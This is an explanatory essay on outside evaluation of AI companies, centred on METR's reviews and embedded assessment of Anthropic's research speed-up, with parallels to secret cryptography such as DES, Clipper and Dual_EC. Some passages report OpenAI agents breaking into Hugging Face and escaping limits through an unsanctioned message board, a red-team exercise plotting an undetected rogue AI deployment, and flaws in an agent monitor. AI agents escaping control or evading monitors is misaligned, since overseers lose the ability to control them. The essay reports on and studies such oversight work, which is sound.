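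Since 1.97 is less than two, the public sentence was consistent with METR's calculation. But a reader who knows only that the factor is between one and two might reasonably guess 1.5, which would mean that a year's worth of progress at the old speed takes eight months. She would think Anthropic was comfortably short of its threshold of two, where the same progress takes six months. By this indicator, Anthropic was much closer, because at a factor of 1.97 that progress takes about six months and three days.

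The sentence also leaves out how unsure Anthropic was. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the errors in such an estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a central estimate of 1.97, the chance that the true factor is above two is

$$P(\text{factor} > 2) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2 - 1.97}{0.3}\right) \approx 46\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a central estimate of 1.5 and the same spread, the chance is about 5%. A company could write "not yet by a factor of 2" in either situation. Anthropic's belief that its own estimate was probably too high would bring the 46% down somewhat, but the company still considered it plausible that it had crossed the line, and the public sentence gives no hint of this.

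Grossman's sceptical apple buyers would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under 2. The volunteers in Jin's experiment were more trusting, and most readers of a company's safety report probably are too. They tend to assume that if the number had been close to 2, someone would have said so.

It is hard to see what Anthropic protected by leaving out the margin. "Probably a little under two, possibly more" reveals no training method, and rivals already knew from the public text that the factor was below two. Anthropic's usual commercial reason could justify withholding the indicator itself or the data behind it, since a rival might learn something from those.

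Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the comparison to be published. It could have redacted the private wording, because it had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's review.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it. She based this on METR's separate investigation of the company's research speed, published on the same day as the review.

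For the 83 days between Anthropic's report and METR's review, the public had the report's statement but not its margin. If research was going twice as fast, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about five and a half months at its earlier pace.

### Mistakes that a reviewer would not see

METR found the missing survey answer, the training pressure and the lost margin in material that Anthropic had given it. This kind of review is good at catching a public summary that overstates the private evidence, and honest mistakes when someone asks the right question. It is much worse at catching something the company left out of both versions or doesn't know.

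METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February risk report. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. It then downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so METR would not have found it by reading the private version of those sections, however carefully. METR might have found it by asking whether the filters were on for every user, including contractors, just as it had led Anthropic to check another assumption by asking about the chain of thought.

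"Reviewed by METR" can also describe very different amounts of work. For the August report's section on automated research, METR had extensive internal data as well as the private text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the private text, and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Yet misalignment was the danger for which Anthropic had just raised its rating. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the report itself but had not done so when the report came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

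METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating in both sabotage reports and in both sections on automated research. If METR always agreed with Anthropic, its agreement would not be evidence that the ratings were right. Its verdict in May is some evidence that it doesn't always agree, because it said publicly that Anthropic's argument had failed, even though it accepted the conclusion. But METR has not yet had to say that a model was dangerous when Anthropic had called it safe, which would be a harder test of both organizations.

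METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on the public already using it. That reassurance was missing for Model 2, because Anthropic planned to keep it inside the company, where only its own staff would see what it did.

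## Evaluators inside the companies, and what readers were shown

The public couldn't use Model 2, so outsiders had to go inside Anthropic and ask to learn how such models were changing its research. METR did this in the autumn of 2026 through an *embedded assessment*, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They choose what to investigate and gather the evidence themselves, whereas an external reviewer mostly judges an argument the company has already written.

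METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It is the fullest test so far of whether trusted outsiders can make up for evidence the public never sees.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, or one person working for a little over half a year. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used to train models, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which went mostly towards analysing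 the data. Claude therefore helped to estimate how much it was speeding up Anthropic.

METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data unprecedented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data, which includes measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa explains that these dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

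But METR worked only from records and conversations. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it used Anthropic's scores for them.

Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion, so it doesn't know what the check would have found. Because METR reported the change, readers at least know that something is missing, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model.

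METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period of close contact between the two organisations, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### Around twice as fast

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. Short versions omit much of this. For example, the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

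The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

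The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, since it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how far apart the tests are assumed to be in difficulty. Suppose a company's models master test A, then test B a year later, then test C six months after that. Progress has doubled in speed if the step from B to C is as large as the step from A to B, but it hasn't sped up if the second step is half as large. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

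The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger.

On the benchmarks alone, a reader could defend almost any estimate from a barely noticeable speed-up to a tripling. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of evidence that it saw and couldn't publish. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the index is only the part of its case it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations," so it would be wrong to assume that Anthropic is withholding proof.

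METR then guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%. By that guess, if Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the answer. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. It did not find that Claude was improving itself unaided. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life."

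### What Anthropic removed

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how fast training methods are improving, apart from increases in computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

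Readers can see from the table that the figures on algorithmic progress are missing, but not whether those figures supported METR's conclusion strongly or barely.

Anthropic said it cut the confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster. METR had agreed with Anthropic's redactions in the 2025 pilot, but this time it recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

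METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so making this criticism took some courage. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has little reason to invent complaints, which makes this one easy to believe. But the same dependence makes it harder to know what METR would have written if its access had not been at stake.

Anthropic's reason is plausible for at least some of what it removed. If a rival learned that Anthropic's methods for one stage of training had improved enormously and those for another had stalled, it would know where to put its own researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason for not giving the public more of the reasoning behind the 80% guess is less clear, since the guess itself is already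 public. Perhaps METR can't explain the reasoning without citing the measurements, but outsiders can't confirm that.

### What a reader can still check

The sudden change in late 2025 is the easiest part to check. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, that it is visible in Epoch's ordinary index, which anyone can look up without needing Anthropic's version or any internal models.

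It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's progress became permanently faster or just jumped once. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump, though he says someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was one and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR thought the internal models made a lasting speedup more likely.

Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), tried this with the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw it without the trend lines, with public models only, and with only the largest models of each period. dprkay expected a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration, and found that the data fitted this quite well if progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before it. An outsider could produce this serious alternative to METR's 1.9 because METR had published the points on the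 graph as well as the number. But some of the most important points are scores for models that only Anthropic can test.

The cause of the speed-up is much harder to check, and nostalgebraist has a rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from training *reasoning models* as OpenAI did, only later. Companies train these models by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's progress on the same index also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced them in 2024, and AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that by helping with the research. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed about a year later.

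METR's account is compatible with this, since it accepts that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why Anthropic was still progressing so fast a year later. To settle it, a reader would want to know how much of the recent progress came from reasoning training, and how much of the work on that training was done by AI. METR saw measurements from this kind of training. But as Cotra points out, its reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted, so nostalgebraist can't tell whether METR has a good answer.

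Cotra's own essay suggests a rough way to test whether METR's conclusion is at least consistent. She treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and the quality of the methods, so their growth rates add up. Write $g_C$ for the growth rate of compute and $g_M$ for that of methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires

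$$2\,(g_C + g_M) = g_C + 3\,g_M,$$

which means that methods must improve three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$. In the simplest model where these matter equally, output is proportional to $\sqrt{L E}$. To triple it with the same $E$, Anthropic would need nine times as much labour.

Other reasonable assumptions give a factor between four and nine. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. For comparison, Anthropic's staff thought, on average in informal Slack polls, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October.

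The two figures are surprisingly close. If the staff had said that AI made them only twice as fast, it would have been hard to believe that AI had doubled the company's progress. But METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. It had good reason, because the programmers in its earlier trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion may matter most to a government, but it is also the hardest for readers to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

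Outsiders could wait and see whether progress speeds up again. If it did, nostalgebraist's explanation would look less likely, since a company can adopt reasoning training only once. Steady progress at the new rate would be compatible with both explanations, because Cotra argues that as ideas get harder to find, AI would have to help more and more just to maintain the present pace. Outsiders would also need Anthropic to keep publishing scores for its internal models, and waiting for those scores would leave less time to act if the warning is right.

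For the rest, readers have to decide how far to trust METR. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That helps, because people are more convincing when the evidence changes their minds than when it confirms what they expected, even if nobody else can see that evidence.

Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but its agreement is harder to interpret because the company has reasons to favor both high and low estimates of how much its research has sped up. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its research is going twice as fast. But a factor of two would put it at the early warning threshold in its own safety policy, and in August it had told the public it hadn't reached that threshold.

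### What METR could show elsewhere

METR had already worked with several companies at once for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026, which studied the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought, and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence.

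So the companies had a say over the evidence in May as well, but METR had produced more of it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be an evil Claude and trying to work out how to start a "rogue AI deployment" (a copy of the model running outside the company's control) without getting caught. Someone who has done this can describe his own attempts, even if the company asks him to leave out the details of a weakness. In the autumn, METR was interpreting Anthropic's measurements of Anthropic's research, and had produced much less of the evidence itself.

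METR also published what it calls a "brief independent investigation" of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The public had other sources, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in itself. By early September, the chair of the House of Commons' science committee could write in a letter to a minister, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that the agents had escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. If OpenAI had kept METR from describing the attack, readers could still have compared METR's report with Hugging Face's disclosure.

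Only Anthropic has records of how its training methods improved. Those records might help rivals a lot in building better models, while an account of a past break-in gives them little help. How much evidence METR could show therefore depended a good deal on what it was studying, as well as on how open the company was.

In a third example, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a three-week exercise at OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents, as it stood on 21 July and earlier. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, so readers have only the company's word for it.

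### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, he asked for the complete version by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline and refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the information is "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called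 this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

White also called METR's findings serious and said the committee was right to examine them. The letter mentions that Dario Amodei had just proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. That proposal is in tension with the refusal, because legislators can't set a sensible speed limit without a way to measure speed, and Anthropic's best measurements are among the things it removed.

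Byrne (2026) replied that day, asking for a copy in confidence. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of public view, but argued that it could still be shown privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. He said Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

I think Byrne's argument is stronger, because White's is about what rivals would do with the information, and a parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models. Anthropic could reasonably reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely and that a single leak would help every rival, but White doesn't make that argument in the letter. The committee might also struggle to interpret measurements that METR and Anthropic's researchers found ambiguous, though it could ask for expert help.

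His second request is also useful because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fears that rivals will speed up dangerous research or merely wants to stay ahead of them, and neither motive is a strong reason to refuse a confidential reader who builds no models. If Anthropic refuses her as well, it will have to cite the risk of leaks, or readers may suspect that the evidence is embarrassing.

A confidential copy would let a second group, the committee, read the evidence. Its members are chosen by voters instead of by Anthropic, and they don't need the company to invite them back. The public still couldn't check the evidence directly, but if the committee agreed with METR, people who distrust evaluators with close ties to the companies would have more reason to believe the result.

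Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if that was the only way to get the assessment, but he thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the subject. Byrne's letter sets a new deadline of 11 December but does not include a subpoena.

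## Secret cryptography after it was revealed

Outsiders may have to wait years to see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. In cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, some similar disputes over secret evidence have ended. Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies did most of the serious work in secret, above all the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain. Researchers at universities and companies then developed the field openly and rediscovered much of what the agencies knew. The agencies eventually released some of their files, so we can now check some of their old claims.

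### GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand. By the 1960s, distributing these keys was difficult for the armed forces, but James Ellis of GCHQ assumed, like everyone else, that it was unavoidable. Then he read a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he had made it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether the same could be done with written messages, and proving within minutes that it could.

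His proof, which he wrote up in January 1970, relied on look-up tables far too big to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The receiver picks two large prime numbers and announces only their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the primes, and nobody knew a fast way to work them out from the product.

In a small example, the primes are 5 and 7, and their product is 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides the result by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. The receiver uses the primes to calculate the exponent he needs, which is 11. He raises 18 to the 11th power and divides the result by 35, which leaves the original number, 2, as the remainder. An eavesdropper can easily factor 35, but not a number hundreds of digits long.

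Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, later found a simple way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. They publicly choose a number $x$ and a large modulus (a number to divide by, keeping only the remainder). Each picks a secret number, $a$ or $b$. They send each other $x^a$ and $x^b$, and both can then calculate

$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a = x^{ab}.$$

An eavesdropper sees $x^a$ and $x^b$ but can't easily get $x^{ab}$ from them.

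Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published this second method in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published a more general form of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, when it released Ellis's history.

Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim, but *Going to War over Prime Numbers* includes a historian's complaint that GCHQ had selected the papers it released and that outsiders could not authenticate them. There is now some independent support for the claim. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) points to a secret 1986 NSA review that already cited the three men. The evidence is weakest for Williamson's key exchange. His paper on it is dated August 1976, a few months after Diffie and Hellman first raised the possibility of public-key cryptography in print, so we have to rely on Ellis's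 word that Williamson thought of it much earlier.

GCHQ made little use of its lead. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood why the discovery mattered. Soldiers get their keys through a chain of command and rarely need to write securely to strangers, whereas businesses need to all the time. GCHQ also missed digital signatures, which let a stranger check who wrote a message. But Ellis had started from the problem of managing keys, so Schneier goes too far when he says that GCHQ didn't see its discovery as a solution to that problem.

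Computers were also too slow. Hannigan (2016), speaking as GCHQ's director in *Front doors and strong locks*, blames the high cost of processing. Williamson (1976) guessed in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key.

Williamson also wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption," because he couldn't prove that his method was secure. He felt that one of his shortcuts should have a flaw, but he couldn't find one, so he asked his colleagues to look. He regretted not knowing enough to follow the published research on how hard such calculations are.

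Ellis defended secrecy by arguing that cryptographers in closed communities get enough professional contact to maintain the quality of their work. The quality of GCHQ's mathematics supports his argument, but a handful of colleagues could not give Williamson much confidence in that mathematics. After 1977, mathematicians around the world could try to break RSA, and their failure gave users a reason to trust it that GCHQ could never have produced internally.

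### The unexplained tables in DES

In the 1970s, the American government wanted a standard cipher for its unclassified data. IBM designed one, the NSA helped to evaluate it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The full algorithm was public, but IBM would not explain how it had chosen the *S-boxes*, eight tables that each replace six bits with four. Most of the cipher's strength depends on these tables, because the other steps are simple enough to undo with ordinary algebra.

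Outsiders suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) describes how 42 experts discussed this in September 1976. IBM's designer admitted that the tables weren't random. He said IBM had worked out its criteria independently, but some matched classified ones and the designers had agreed not to publish them. He also said 17 person-years of analysis had found no shortcut to breaking the cipher. One participant had studied the tables and found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trapdoor. Most of the others accepted IBM's explanation.

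Senate staff then investigated with access to classified evidence. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the NSA had not tampered with the design. The public received only this four-page summary, which didn't explain what the tables were for.

The answer came from two researchers in Israel. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, presented an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. (The real cipher repeats its basic step for 16 rounds.) Their attack follows the difference between two messages instead of following either message by itself. Write $\oplus$ for the operation that marks where two strings of bits differ, which is also how DES mixes in the key. If it mixes messages $a$ and $b$ with the same key $k$, the key cancels out:

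$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b.$$

The S-boxes then scramble this difference unevenly. For one input difference in the first box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs lead to the same output difference. An attacker can encrypt a huge number of pairs, wait for one that follows a likely chain of differences through the whole cipher, and use it to work out the key.

The attack works much less well against all 16 rounds, and IBM had planned it that way. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the rest of IBM's team had known about this attack by 1974. They had designed the S-boxes to resist it and arranged them to make the attacker's best chain as unlikely as possible. That chain gets through two rounds with a probability of 35 in 8,192. The attacker needs it to hold for twelve rounds, so the probability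 is

$$\left(\frac{35}{8192}\right)^6 \approx 2^{-47}.$$

He would therefore have to get the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of his choice, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. NTT, the Japanese telephone company, designed a cipher called FEAL without knowing what IBM knew, and outside researchers used early forms of the attack against it in 1988 and 1990. The secrecy presumably helped the NSA, which wanted to read foreign messages, but it left anyone who relied on FEAL with less protection than they thought.

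The experts who knew the secret had also missed a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Japan developed in the early 1990s. It needs less text than differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the text. Coppersmith wrote that one of IBM's criteria had helped against it, but that a stronger one would have helped more. As far as he could remember, the stronger criterion hadn't been on IBM's list. He didn't think the new attack was a practical threat either.

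Some participants in the 1976 workshop had proposed mixing IBM's tables with others chosen by the government's standards bureau and by a professional society of engineers. If the three had chosen independently, none of them could have planted a trapdoor alone. This was a sensible precaution, but mixing them would almost certainly have weakened the cipher by ruining the tables' resistance to differential cryptanalysis, which the proposers didn't know existed.

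### The key that was too short

The key length was public, and the critics were right about it. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are $2^{56}$ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion, and a fast enough machine could try them all. Senate staff found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a reduced key was long enough, but Johnson writes in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history, that the agency tried to bargain IBM down from 64 bits to 48 and they compromised on 56. Removing eight bits made a full search 256 times easier.

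Workshop participants estimated that a machine that could search all the keys would cost between $20 million and $200 million. The participant who gave the highest figure said the machine could not be ready before 1981 and would never be built. Others said costs would fall tenfold every five years. At that rate, even a machine that cost $200 million in 1981 would cost about $80,000 by 1998.

In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, announced that it had built a machine for cracking DES for less than $250,000. The machine found a key in 56 hours, with some luck, after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes an official who told a Senate subcommittee earlier that year that cracking a single message had taken 14,000 computers four months and that the FBI obviously didn't have such resources.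 The official may have been right about the FBI, but the statement didn't cover what a purpose-built machine could do.

Outsiders spent years worrying about both the S-boxes, which were sound, and the key, which was too short. They judged the key much more accurately because they could calculate the cost of breaking it from the price of computer chips.

### A standard withdrawn without a reason

The NSA also designed SHA, a *hash function* that the government published in 1993. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, which for SHA is 160 bits long. People sign the fingerprint instead of the document, so a forger would want to find two documents that share a fingerprint. Finding such a pair by trial and error should take about $2^{80}$ attempts.

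Soon afterwards, the NSA withdrew SHA because of a flaw, which it didn't describe. The replacement, SHA-1, differed only in one extra step that shifts some bits by one place. Outsiders could see what had changed but not why, and a suspicious one might have wondered whether the change weakened the function.

In 1998, two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, worked out how to find matching documents for the original version, by then known as SHA-0, in about $2^{61}$ attempts, roughly half a million times fewer than trial and error. The extra step in SHA-1 protected it from their method. Outsiders had been right to switch when SHA-1 came out in 1995, though for about three years they had to take the NSA's word that it was more secure.

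The repaired version, SHA-1, also had weaknesses. Chinese researchers found a theoretical attack on it in 2005, and in 2017 a team from Google and a Dutch research institute produced two different files with the same fingerprint. The NSA may not have known about these weaknesses in 1995, but if it had published the original flaw, other researchers could have started looking for related ones sooner.

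### Five experts and the Clipper chip

In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with a court order. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that each conversation would begin with a copy of its key, encrypted with another key known to the government. The chip used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and classified as secret.

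People suspected another trapdoor, so the government offered to let outside experts see the cipher and report their findings publicly. The experts would need security clearances. The government approached eleven, and six declined. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) gives the conclusions of the other five. One of them, Walter Tuchman, had been on the IBM team that designed DES.

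The reviewers met for three days in June and three in July, did some work separately in between, and published on 28 July. They wrote that a full evaluation would take many person-years, so they mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack. They also ran their own tests, including some on an NSA supercomputer with help from the agency's staff, and checked whether differential cryptanalysis would work. They found "no significant risk" that anyone could break the cipher by a shortcut, and said its strength didn't depend on keeping it secret.

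A Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key. They argued that if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it will take $24 \times 1.5 = 36$ years for breaking Skipjack by brute force to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993. This calculation is correct, but they also reassured readers that nobody had demonstrated an ability to break DES. That was an odd reassurance, because the NSA was the organisation most likely to have that ability and was unlikely to reveal it.

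The government had asked the five to assess the cipher, not to decide whether the police should have a copy of everyone's keys. They recognised that the security of a call also depended on the rest of the system, including the *law enforcement access field*, the block of data that carries the locked copy of the key. NSA staff briefed them on it in June, but parts of the system were still being designed, so they left it for a later report.

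Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw there the following year. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a user could use the encryption without giving the police a usable key. The receiving device decrypts only after it receives an access field that looks valid, but it tests the field with a checksum of only 16 bits. A random field therefore passes about once in $2^{16}$, or 65,536, tries. Blaze fed random fields to a prototype card with the same system as Clipper until one passed, which would take about 42 minutes on average. That is too long to wait at the start of a phone call but not for an email. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to more than five years.

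The New York Times (1994) reported Blaze's explanation that the flaw would let two people hide their conversation from the police, but wouldn't let a third party break into anyone's. NIST (1994), the standards agency that had invited the reviewers, replied that the system had met its basic design objective. It had met that objective for users who didn't try to cheat. But one of the government's two reasons for keeping Skipjack secret was to stop people from building devices that worked with Clipper and left out the police's copy of the key. Blaze got much the same result from an official card, without knowing how the cipher worked.

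### A week with the published cipher

The government made Skipjack public on 24 June 1998. Skipjack uses the XOR operation 320 times to encrypt a block of text. By 2 July, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had an attack on a version with three of those operations removed, described in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998). The attack needed 512 chosen messages and about a million steps, which even a home computer of the time could manage quickly.

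Within months, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir also found an attack on a version of Skipjack with 31 of its 32 rounds that was somewhat faster than trying every key. They looked for differences between messages that could never occur and ruled out any key that would produce one. The attack was still far too slow to be practical, and it didn't work on the full cipher.

The five reviewers had therefore been right that Skipjack could survive publication. But readers could not tell from "no significant risk" how small the safety margin was. Perhaps the NSA knew exactly how many rounds it needed and saw no reason to add more. The reviewers could hardly have tested for a method that nobody had published. New attacks often come from someone trying to break a particular cipher, which is a good argument for letting more people see each one. Landau, in a survey of DES, notes that rivals found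 a weakness in a German cipher called Magenta during the first public meeting to discuss it, though other flaws take years to find.

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard with several ways to generate such numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knew a fast way to recover the number from the result.

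The generator keeps a secret number $s$. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point $sQ$, and uses the horizontal coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret number. Now suppose somebody knows a number $e$ for which $P = eQ$. From one output, she can recover $sQ$ and calculate

$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,$$

which gives her the next secret number and therefore everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but she only has to try the 65,536 possibilities. She could then work out keys that people had made with it.

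Finding $e$ from $P$ and $Q$ should be practically impossible. But whoever chose the points could have picked $e$ first and calculated one point from the other. The standard didn't explain where its points came from.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a short conference talk in 2007. They did not accuse anyone, because they had shown only that a back door was possible. Some companies used the generator anyway, although it was much slower than the alternatives.

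In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that internal memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. That month, NIST told people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has published $e$, so the case against the NSA still depends on the leaked documents and on how hard it is to explain the design any other way.

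Other people could exploit the same design. Juniper Networks used the generator with its own $Q$ in some of its firewalls, and in 2015 it found unauthorised code in them. Outside researchers worked out that someone had replaced Juniper's $Q$ with another point. Whoever had chosen the new point would be able to decrypt customers' traffic.

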